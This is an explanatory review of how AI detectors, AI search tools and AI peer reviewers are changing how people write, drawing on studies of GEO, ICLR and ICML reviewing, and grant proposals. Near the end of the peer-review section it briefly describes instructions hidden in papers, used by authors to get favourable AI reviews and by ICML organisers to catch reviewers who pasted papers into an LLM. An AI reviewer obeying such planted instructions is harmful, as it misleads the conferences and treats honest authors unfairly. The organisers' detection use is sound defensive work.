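Detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four of them on a large collection of human and AI text. The commercial tools did better than the open-source one, and the best, Pangram, almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was the only one that could keep wrongful flags to at most 0.5% of human texts and still catch AI text reliably. Even at that rate, a university that checked 20,000 human-written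 essays a year would wrongly flag up to 100 of them. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but let more AI text through.

A writer can get a much worse result if the reader uses a different detector. In *The AI Detection False Economy*, Betts (2026) reports that he wrote an article without AI and that detectors rated it 100%, 78% and 42% AI. One article is weak evidence of average error rates, but it shows why some writers don't trust that working honestly will protect them.

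People who write in a second language or rely on translation face a higher risk of being flagged. Morgenstern and colleagues summarise earlier research in which detectors disproportionately flagged non-native and translated English. In one test, 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of texts by people, but only 76% of texts that people had written in another language and a machine had translated into English. A machine chose the English words in those translations, so the flags were not entirely wrong, but the ideas and the composition were human. The test dates from 2023, and the best current detectors may do better. The low error rates that Jabarian and Imas report for Pangram apply to their own collection of texts and do not show how it treats second-language writers.

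A false accusation probably also does more damage to people with little standing, because a student or first-time novelist may have only her word, while an established author can point to decades of earlier work. According to research that Mezeklieva reviews, the harm to a person's reputation can last after the accuser withdraws the charge. A few people can also make most of the accusations. On Wikipedia, three editors placed about 70% of the flags that Morgenstern and colleagues could attribute to a particular editor, and by late summer 2026 many flags included no reason beyond a link to a noticeboard.

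### *Shy Girl*

Publishing's best-known dispute of this kind concerns *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a young woman forced to live as a man's pet. Mia Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Early reviews were good, and Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, planned to release it in the United States in May 2026. Then readers began saying it sounded like AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette dropped the book in March, a day after *The New York Times* showed the publisher evidence that the novel was AI-generated. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette also withdrew the British edition after an investigation concluded that AI had generated large portions of the text.

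According to Publishers Weekly (2026), Ballard told *The New York Times* that her writing was original, but also said a friend had been involved in the editing. One commentator quoted there wrote that Hachette had cancelled her "without a chance to defend herself". Given Hachette's findings, the case is not a clear example of a false accusation. It is unclear how much software contributed to the decision. Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations. Here Is What Actually Happened* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, reports that a detection company rated the manuscript 78% machine-generated, but readers had also raised suspicions.

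Many readers had enjoyed the book before anyone questioned its origin. Its release ended because of a judgment about who wrote it, so other writers who fear the same judgment may try to make their prose look more human even if they have never used AI. Such disputes have continued. In *This is supposed to be hard*, Southard (2026) mentions a November case in which an agent withdrew a romance novel from submission over suspected AI use, and finds little agreement among writers about how to verify such accusations.

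### A new "human" style?

There are many ways to write unlike an AI, so trying to do so could make writing more varied. Mezeklieva's thesis tested what happens when people try. She asked 105 native English speakers, working in chains of five, to edit 21 news articles written by GPT-5.2. Each person revised the previous person's version so that a professor would believe a human had written it. After each round, GPT-5.2 imitated the latest edits in two other articles, which the next person saw as examples of how the AI now wrote.

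In 100 of the 105 cases, participants thought their edits had made the text more convincing. But the vocabulary became steadily less varied. Mezeklieva measured roughly how many words a text runs before repetition pulls its variety below a set level, and this number fell by about ten in each round. Variety also fell when she pooled the articles from each round, so the editors were not each settling on a different set of simple words. Sentence structure did not change consistently. Many participants said they had chosen simpler words, shortened sentences or cut examples.

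The experiment had no comparison group that edited the articles for another purpose, and five rounds of quick editing might simplify any text. The editors also worked alone, whereas groups that talk to each other can invent new forms. Mezeklieva cites research that interprets "brain rot" slang as young people's way of staying ahead of AI. Still, her results suggest that separate writers with the same aim may all simplify.

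Unlike a gatekeeper that rewards rarity, a detector gives writers a reason to differ only from AI, not from each other, so they can all change their writing in the same way. If the signs people look for depend on the setting, as Morgenstern and colleagues found, each setting will probably develop its own uniform style, such as blunt, emotional student essays and very neutral encyclopedia articles.

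Lists of warning signs could make each of these styles narrower. Wikipedia's editors maintain a page of signs of AI writing, and editors who cite it when they flag text give a narrower range of reasons than those who don't. If writers consult such lists too, they will all avoid the same features.

A style adopted to seem human may also stop working as AI models change. Many people treat the em dash as a sign of AI, but according to 程, GPT-6 Astra now uses it only an eighth as often as people do. If that figure is right, a writer who gives up dashes to seem human writes more like the newest models. Mezeklieva notes that people still associate "delve" with AI although recent models overuse it less, so writers may go on avoiding the habits of models that few people still use.

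Detectors may also have trouble keeping up. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI vocabulary is creeping into research written under human names* reported on research into machine text that enters the scientific record after AI has rewritten it to look human. If detectors learn from such text as examples of human writing, they learn to treat the disguise as a sign of a human author. A person with her own style could then look less human to a detector than an AI that has copied the current idea of a human style.

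## Is AI search changing what people publish on the web?

Web publishers may gain by writing pages that AI search tools are likely to use. Tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer a question in prose and link to a few pages as sources. Those links bring in few readers. The Pew Research Center analyzed 68,879 Google searches and found that only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked one of its sources, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and points out that a page without a citation gets no such visits at all. Publishers can therefore turn to generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of changing web pages so that AI search tools use and cite them.

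### From a question to a citation

A page has to get through several steps before an AI search tool cites it. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet services every day for 90 days, ending in September 2026. They then repeated the questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which show what ChatGPT searches for and which pages it gets back.

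ChatGPT does not always search the web before answering. It cited nothing in 31% of its answers, mostly to questions that it tended to answer without searching. When it did search, it rewrote each question as about four short queries, keeping only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28%, so a page can match the user's question but not the queries. When the researchers asked the same question twice on one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by 2.7% and the two sets of cited pages by 15%.

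The search then returns a ranked list of pages. ChatGPT received 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited only pages on its list, choosing 44% of those ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

Next, software extracts the text. It may fail on a page that needs JavaScript to display its content, or cut off a long page before the useful part. Finally, the model writes an answer from the text it has and chooses which sources to cite. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the model behind ChatGPT the same eight sources in different orders. The model cited a source 60% of the time when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

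Tian and colleagues used an LLM to estimate why AI search systems retrieve some pages but don't cite them. The LLM compared 949 pairs of pages retrieved for the same question, one cited and one not. It classified 65.5% of the uncited pages as lacking information that would answer the question, 23.6% as having technical faults, 5.4% as containing the answer but presenting it badly, and 5.5% as losing for reasons outside the page, such as a better-known rival. Three people who relabelled 100 of the pairs agreed with the LLM on 84%.

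The method counts each page only at the first step where it fails, so bad presentation may be more common than 5.4%. Even so, an AI search tool probably puts less pressure on prose style than an LLM judge that compares two descriptions of the same product, because most of the uncited pages would have needed different information rather than different wording.

### Can rewriting a page help?

Early experiments in generative engine optimization (GEO) suggested that AI search could change what people publish. In 2024, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues had an LLM rewrite pages that a model would use to answer a question, for instance by adding quotations, statistics or references. According to the summary in *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025), visibility rose by up to 40%, with the largest gains for lower-ranked websites. The researchers measured visibility mainly by how much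 of the answer drew on the page, giving more weight to sentences earlier in the answer.

Aggarwal's team chose the rewriting methods by hand, but Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built a system called AutoGEO that derives its own rules. For each of thousands of questions, it compares the page that an answer used most with the one it used least. An LLM writes an explanation of why the first page was used more, and further steps merge the explanations into a short list of rules. The rules are to put the conclusion first, cover the topic fully, give specific evidence, cut filler, and keep a neutral tone without personal opinions.

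In the main test, each answer drew on five pages, so an average page supplied 20% of it. After AutoGEO rewrote a page, its share rose to 44% on research questions with Gemini, compared with 28% for the best of the older methods. The rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%, which looks like more evidence that LLMs have similar preferences. But Gemini models wrote the explanations for all three and were told to consider structure, completeness and conciseness, so some of the overlap may come from how Gemini wrote the explanations. The rules differed more by subject than by model. Those for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with the rules for two more general sets of questions.

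*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the older methods more broadly and found that they rarely helped. It used more than 1,900 questions and six kinds of content, from news to video games, to measure whether rewriting a page made the model cite it earlier in the answer. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three of 54 combinations of method and content brought a significant improvement, all of them in product recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them, none did. Some methods made the model cite pages later. For example, adding statistics to pages on debated questions moved them down by 0.8 places on average.

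The most successful rewrite put an LLM-written summary at the top of the page and raised retail products by 0.36 places. Moving the unaltered page to the top of the model's input raised it by 2.77 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimization still matters far more than generative engine optimization.

Their experiment is better evidence that rank matters than that SEO works, because the researchers put the page first themselves. A high rank on Google may not secure that position. In Chen and Koudas's data, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that appeared there.

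A page can fill more of an answer without the model citing it earlier, so the results of Wu and Puerto conflict less than they seem to. Publishers probably care more about whether they get a link at all, which Tian and colleagues measured. AutoGEO's rewriting raised the citation rate from 57% to 69% overall, but lowered it on five of ten topics. Tian's system, which diagnoses each page and repairs only the fault it finds, reached 80% while changing about 5% of the text. With ChatGPT's web search, the rate rose from 39% to 48%. However, the researchers had told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, and 160 queries are probably too few to rule out chance.

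A method that works may also stop helping once rivals use it. Puerto and colleagues applied the same rewrite to between one and ten competing pages, and the average gain shrank towards zero as more pages used it, because one page can move up only if another moves down. Publishers might still keep the method because anyone who dropped it could fall behind, so everyone could end up with the same format and no advantage from it.

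Reading rival pages before choosing how to rewrite a page may help it stand out. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a model to do this. With one of the two LLMs they tested, the page's share of the answer reached 33%, compared with 27% under AutoGEO's fixed rules, and it fell less when rivals optimised too. Such a tool could lead publishers to make their pages differ from each other, at least within the 15 rewriting strategies it can combine.

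### What cited pages have in common

GEO advice often includes adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box or an author's name. Chen and Koudas tested this advice by comparing pages across different websites (middle column of the table) and within the same website (last column). Each figure is the difference in citations associated with that practice.

| Practice | Different websites | Same website |
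|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Labels for machines (schema.org markup) | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero. Popular websites use these features more and also get more citations for other reasons, so comparing different websites makes a feature such as an FAQ block look more effective than it is.

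Within websites, how well a page matched the questions people ask did matter. A title that matched better by one standard deviation (a typical difference between pages) went with 14% more citations, and a better match in the page's best-matching paragraph went with 15.5% more. That paragraph did not need to come early, as it was typically almost halfway down the page. Chen and Chen describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues. LLMs weighing conflicting evidence found a text more convincing when it began with the user's question, while changes of style had little effect.

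All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's searches retrieved a page, and how high they ranked it, explained 32%. This is an association, and retrieval depends partly on the text, but it makes it unlikely that publishers could find a formula to copy. The study used small models, including GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, and its questions came from the clients of a monitoring platform that the researchers run. They found similar patterns for 55 questions about business software, but answers about history or health may draw on a different mix of pages.

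The type of website also matters, but not consistently. Chen and Chen reported in 2025 that AI search overwhelmingly favours third-party sources, such as reviews and independent publications, over brands' own pages, while Google mixes the two more evenly. In 2026, Chen and Koudas, who both worked on that study, tested questions about internet providers. They found that 83% of Gemini's citations went to third parties, but 64% of ChatGPT's went to the providers' own websites. Many of the questions were about prices and customer support, which a provider's own site is well placed to answer.

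Little-known companies depend more on what others write about them. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named a small software vendor, the odds that its answer would also name the vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with four times for the internet providers. This gives small companies a reason to seek reviews and press coverage, which could change who writes about products more than how they write.

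### Are publishers rewriting their pages?

The GEO experiments show what rewriting could achieve, but the researchers' own software did the rewriting, so they don't show how many publishers do it. Chen and Koudas downloaded each page only once, so they couldn't tell whether pages had changed. In the quarter of websites with the most citations, 43% of pages had an FAQ block, compared with 23% in the quarter with the fewest. Publishers may have added many of these blocks for Google, as the food writer Sean Bromilow did with his questions about cucamelons, or for their readers.

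Archived copies of the same pages would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether publishers changed their titles, summaries and headings after AI search became popular, and whether publishers who try to keep AI tools away made the same changes. Some publishers do try, but they often fail. Of the pages ChatGPT cited, 7.1% had instructions telling its search crawler not to access them.

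Public relations firms are trying to write for chatbots. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay for The American Scholar, Kagan-Kans (2025) reports that they recommend a clear structure, a statement of what the text will do, and as many headed sections as possible. He concludes, "You must write more like ChatGPT." In The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing*, Henry Oliver asked ChatGPT how a literary critic should write for an AI audience. It told him to write for people first, but to include explicit claims and summaries that are easy to extract. If many writers follow such advice, web pages could become more alike in structure, even though headings and FAQ blocks bring few extra citations. SEO advice similarly spread habits that Google says it does not require.

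### Writing for the training data

Some writers want to influence what AI models learn, whether or not a search tool ever cites them. A model can retrieve a text while answering a question, or learn from it during training, when its developer adjusts the model to predict a huge collection of writing. A publisher can check within days whether a search tool cites a page, but a writer can hardly tell how one essay affected a model. Search tools also favor pages that answer a particular question, while writers who hope to shape a model's knowledge have reason to write about many subjects and make all their work free to read.

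In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) recommends writing for AIs, because writers can teach them things they do not know and persuade them of a point of view. He thinks that even slightly persuading an LLM increases a writer's influence over people, since he already uses LLMs at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to follow. He also suggests being nice to AIs, because they may have learned from human behaviour to favour those who favour them, though he calls this conjecture. Finally, he sees a chance of intellectual immortality, because future models could tell a writer's great-grandchildren what she thought.

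Kagan-Kans traces these arguments to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who also makes a bolder one. Gwern expects AI to reach human ability at nearly all intellectual work around the end of the decade and then to learn mostly from material it generates itself. Gwern therefore argues that people who want to influence AI's character should publish now, while it still learns from human writing. Gwern also thinks a future AI could recreate people from the texts they leave behind. The "shoggoth" of the title is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories and a nickname for an AI that humans cannot understand.

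The argument depends on whether early influence grows as models improve. Persuasive ideas might become more influential with each round of training, or later models might rely less on human texts and more on their own reasoning. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told Kagan-Kans that the second case seems to leave people "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence".

Scott Alexander presses this objection further in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. On sensitive subjects such as religion, he expects companies to train their models to be neutral, whatever the texts in the training data argue. Without that training, one essay would barely affect a model that averaged everything it had read, and a superintelligent model could work through the question without it. An essay could influence only an AI between these extremes, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would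 produce one. He sees some value in explaining facts that a chatbot can pass on to other people, but only until AIs can review the evidence equally well themselves. The blogger Sean Goedecke agrees that trying to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, but he has written more to get an early "foothold in the training data", so that models will represent his ideas better to other readers.

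Goedecke's account is direct evidence that one writer changed how much he publishes, and Kagan-Kans says there are not many such writers so far. None of the arguments is backed by a test of whether a single author's essays change a model's output.

Indirect evidence suggests that what a model learned in training affects which pages it finds. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model for recommendations without letting it search. When it later searched, it included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand for the question, and in 11% otherwise. If a model has learned about a company in training, that may therefore also help the company get retrieved. But well-known brands also have more pages and links, and the study did not test the effect of changing what the model had learned.

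Writing for training data could even make writers less alike. Cowen advises those who want to be remembered to write about many subjects and to reveal "what upsets you, what you really treasure", whereas AutoGEO's rules for search exclude personal opinions. But according to Kagan-Kans, Cowen also argues that writers can skip background that an AI already has, which might leave human readers without it.

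### Would AI readers reward originality and density?

AI search may favour shorter pages than Google did. Bevendorff and colleagues found that higher-ranked product reviews tended to be longer and more repetitive. But among pages that ChatGPT retrieved at the same rank, a page one standard deviation longer had 41% lower odds of being cited. ChatGPT also cited comparison pages and Reddit threads less often than their rank would suggest, and companies' own pages more often.

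Density gives pages only a modest advantage, however. Among pages on the same website, length made no measurable difference to citations over the full 90 days and across all three tools. When Sourirajan and colleagues had pages rewritten more concisely, the pages' share of the answer rose from 20.0% to 23.4% with one LLM, but only from 20.2% to 21.1% with the other.

Original information has a plausible advantage, since a tool that needs a fact found on only one page has to use that page. Original prose has less to gain, because users mostly read the tool's summary and may never see a striking sentence. In Sourirajan's tests, using less common words made almost no difference with one model and slightly reduced the page's share with the other. A new argument also has to match a query the tool writes, which is hard if nobody is asking about it yet.

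Kagan-Kans mentions a more hopeful possibility, that models which understand language will favour good writing over clickbait. He cites PR experts who find that chatbots favour high-quality outlets, but that could reflect the outlets' reputation as much as their prose. By contrast, one commenter on The Common Reader who asked chatbots for feedback found that they pushed every essay towards bullet points and away from digressions. Giving feedback on a draft is a different task from choosing a source, but a writer who uses a chatbot to guess what AI search selects will get the same advice.

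Reputation may be a bigger obstacle for new writers than style. Chen and Koudas found that 47% of ChatGPT's citations went to websites its model could list for the same question without searching. When they compared the citations with the list for a different question, 25% matched. Tian and colleagues expanded a university's page about its machine-learning course to add the missing information, but their AI search system still cited the course platform Coursera instead.

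## Is AI review changing how research is written and funded?

Researchers have more reason than web publishers to care how an AI reads their work, because a few reviews can decide whether a paper is published. AI now writes some of those reviews, with or without permission. In research funding, AI rarely judges proposals, but many applicants use it to write them.

### How far AI review has gone

The largest official trial of AI review took place at AAAI-26, which received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

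In 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

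Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed how they saw the paper. That could still be enough to change some borderline decisions, but every paper got an AI review, so without a comparison group it is unclear how many.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had no official AI review system, but it allowed reviewers to write with LLMs in 2026. Detection software labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used these labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* to compare AI reviews with the rest. An AI review probably mattered more at ICLR than at AAAI-26, because it replaced a human review and included a score.

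In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors choose between two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. The stricter policy banned it. The other allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand the paper and polish their review, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers also stated which policy they preferred, and the organisers used these preferences to match them with papers.

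Some reviewers agreed to the stricter policy and then broke it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers caught 506 people, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught. This method mainly catches reviewers who give the file to an LLM and copy its answer, so the true number of violators was probably higher.

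Other fields are more cautious. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026. It found that 58% of the journals banned reviewers from using AI, compared with 21% of the conferences. Only one conference, AAAI, and one journal, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, ran their own AI reviews. Most of the evidence therefore comes from AI researchers, who probably know better than most how to write for an LLM.

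### Reviews that resemble each other

Authors have more room to differ if their reviewers apply different standards. To test whether AI reviewers do, Baumann and colleagues turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. They measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In the real ICLR data, AI reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The difference is small, but some of the other reviews may also have had AI help, which would make the measured difference smaller.

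The gap between AI and human reviews was larger when the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 ICLR papers. Reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for human reviewers. The models often repeated stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

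AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones, with a similarity of 0.882 compared with 0.811. Some agreement is welcome, since two careful reviewers should notice the same error. Similar reviews of different papers are harder to justify, because a question that could be asked of any paper does little to assess the one under review.

AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. But agreement with people depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Fichtl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between GPT-5's and human scores on 50 ICLR papers, but almost none for two open-weight models, Llama 4 and Qwen3.

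Human review involves a lot of luck. Experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, showed that other reviewers would have reached a different decision on about half of the accepted papers. The consistency of AI review may seem an improvement, but Baumann and colleagues argue that people's different errors partly cancel out, while an algorithmic monoculture repeats the same ones. An unusual paper that one group of people rejects may succeed with the next, but if one AI reviewer rejects it, similar ones probably would too.

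Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison may favor the human scores, because people made the decisions. Most of these papers also probably had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of three scores is usually more reliable than a single score.

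### Rewriting a paper to suit its reviewer

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise their scores without doing more research. They gave an LLM a paper and its AI review, had it rewrite the paper, and sent the new version back to an AI reviewer. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

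For comparison, in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 scored accepted papers only 0.87 points higher than rejected ones. The set-ups differ, but an increase about half that size could change many decisions if an AI reviewer made them.

Most of the changes were to style. The rewrites used more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some edits went beyond style, but most of these added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

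The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals, measured on their abstracts and introductions. Baumann and colleagues warn that scientific writing could converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. Their experiment only simulates how authors might behave. Real authors must answer for what their papers claim, and many would not let a machine rewrite a paper unchecked.

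An LLM did all the rewriting, so the convergence may come mostly from the writing tool rather than the reviewer. Comparing these rewrites with ones the same model wrote for a human reader would show which was responsible.

Some researchers have tried to get positive reviews from AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers. Most conferences forbid this and reject such papers if they find them. These cases show that some authors expect an AI to read their work and try to exploit this, but the visible text stays the same.

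Conference experiments may soon show more about how LLMs affect reviewing than about how they affect what authors write. ICML said it might randomly assign some reviewers to one of its two LLM policies to check whether scores differ. NeurIPS 2026 is randomly assigning reviewers to use no LLM, use one freely, or get structured help from one. Neither experiment changes how authors expect to be reviewed when they write. Comparing papers by ICML authors who allowed LLMs with papers by those who refused wouldn't show whether AI review changes writing either, because the two groups may have written differently anyway.

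### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

In earlier tests, LLM judges preferred machine-written product descriptions and abstracts, so they might also favour LLM-written papers. *LLM-REVal* tested this with three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. For each of 100 human-written ICLR papers, an LLM wrote a paper from the same keywords. The LLM predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, but could not claim a bigger improvement than the human paper had reported.

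AI reviewers scored the LLM's papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average than human papers, and the LLM's acceptance rates were 9 to 24 percentage points higher. Human annotators disagreed with the AI reviewers about the most extreme pairs. The AI reviewers also gave human papers higher scores after an LLM had polished them. Papers that averaged 5.69 before polishing averaged 5.94 after an LLM rewrote 40% of the text and kept the content.

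A much larger study of real reviews reached a different conclusion. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a text as LLM-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that an LLM had written more than 15% of it. The table gives the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review |
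|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and gave LLM-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference could reflect favouritism towards LLM-assisted papers, or it could arise because LLM-assisted reviewers are more lenient with weak papers in general and more of the LLM-assisted papers are weak.

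Suppose reviewers who use an LLM give every weak paper an extra half point and strong papers nothing extra. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers are weak, but only 40% of other papers are, the LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The reviewers then seem to favour LLM-assisted papers by 0.2 points, even though they treat equally good papers the same. This is confounding, because a third factor, the quality of the paper, is linked to both LLM assistance and the extra points.

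The ICLR data fit this explanation. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, but scored good papers hardly any higher. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review within each of the 10,945 papers that had both, the apparent favouritism fell from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They then sorted papers into four quality groups, using one human review they had set aside, and found no significant favouritism in any group.

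These results make strong favouritism unlikely, but they don't rule out a weaker kind, because each of the four groups contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers. A separate analysis that compared different papers of similar quality still showed about half a point of extra leniency in the middle range, where many decisions are close.

The two studies can both be right because they tested different reviewers. *LLM-REVal* used models that reviewed on their own and papers written entirely by an LLM. Most of the reviewers in Sharma and colleagues' study were probably people who used an LLM for part of the work and could change its verdict. Real reviewing may therefore show less favouritism than the simulation as long as people still choose the scores.

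Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers on its own. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer that scores papers so similarly does little to favor one kind of paper over another, though newer models may use more of the scale.

People also seem to keep some control over the final decision. Area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend whether to accept a paper, and up to 49% of their reports at ICLR 2025 showed signs of LLM use. But GPT-4o, given the same reviews, recommended accepting only 19% of papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. If area chairs had simply followed a model like GPT-4o, they would have rejected many more papers.

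### Confident wording and awkward topics

AI reviewers that do not favour AI authors could still favour a style. For *Style Over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues changed the style of 504 ICLR papers while keeping the content the same. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper. For example, a task that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the cautious one. Claude also wrote versions with features typical of native and non-native English, but without grammatical mistakes.

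Six LLMs then reviewed every version. All six scored the confidently worded version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. With a pass mark of 4.5, it would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

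Much of this effect is a penalty for extreme caution. The original papers had 1.5 cautious expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the cautious versions had 13.6. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Most authors would therefore gain little by sounding more confident. This may also explain why scores rose in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment even though the rewrites contained more cautious expressions.

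Authors who hedge heavily have the most to lose, though they sometimes have good reason to hedge. Readers need to know whether an author means that a result holds or only that it may hold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to keep the strength of each claim constant, but that is hard when one version has 17 times as many hedges. They also tested only LLMs on the rewritten papers, and human reviewers might dislike so much hedging too.

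None of the six models showed a significant preference for native or non-native wording. The versions were different enough to tell apart, since three of the models all clearly preferred the native ones when told to put substantial weight on style. Earlier research found preliminary evidence that human reviewers give lower ratings to the same content in non-native English, so AI review, unlike AI detectors, may be fairer to second-language authors in this respect.

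A preference about topics would be harder for authors to satisfy by rewriting. *LLM-REVal* compared papers that expose failures or risks, such as audits of bias, with papers that propose new methods. Human reviewers had given both groups the same scores, but the three AI reviewers scored the papers on failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Repeated revision did not reliably raise these papers' scores. GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions.

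If AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, scientists who wanted to publish would have a reason to study something else, making science less varied in topic as well as in style. But the researchers suggest that tone is part of the problem, since papers written by an LLM stayed positive when discussing risks and did not lose points for discussing them. Authors might then keep their topics and present bad news more positively.

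### Grant proposals move closer to earlier winners

Grants influence research before anyone writes a paper, and the best evidence comes from the two main American research funding agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from 2021 to 2025, including those that failed, which two large universities provided. It also uses the public summaries of about 131,000 funded projects.

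The study estimated LLM use from the words in each summary, and measured a project's distinctiveness by its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. It compared proposals by the same person to allow for differences between researchers. Proposals with more signs of LLM use were less distinctive at both agencies. Among funded projects, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH.

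To test whether an LLM could make proposals look alike just by smoothing their prose, Qian and colleagues had one rewrite summaries from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, without changing the science. The rewritten summaries were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the measure seems to respond to what a project is about. The drop in distinctiveness therefore probably reflects more conventional ideas as well as more conventional wording.

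This test also helps interpret the 6.5% rise in similarity that Baumann and colleagues found. They used a general-purpose measure, while Qian and colleagues used one designed for scientific texts. If rewriting hardly affects the scientific measure, the rise was probably mostly in wording.

At NIH, going from low to high LLM use was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of funding, but at NSF there was no significant association. Funded NIH projects with more LLM use also produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones. The agencies may differ because NIH rewards safe, practical projects more than NSF does, but the researchers stress that this is speculation.

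The title of Northwestern University's own article on the study, *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), claims more than the study can support. Researchers may use LLMs more often for routine proposals than for ambitious ones. Those proposals would then be less distinctive because the projects were routine, and the LLM would have had no effect. Comparing each researcher's proposals only with her other proposals does not solve this problem, because her projects differ too.

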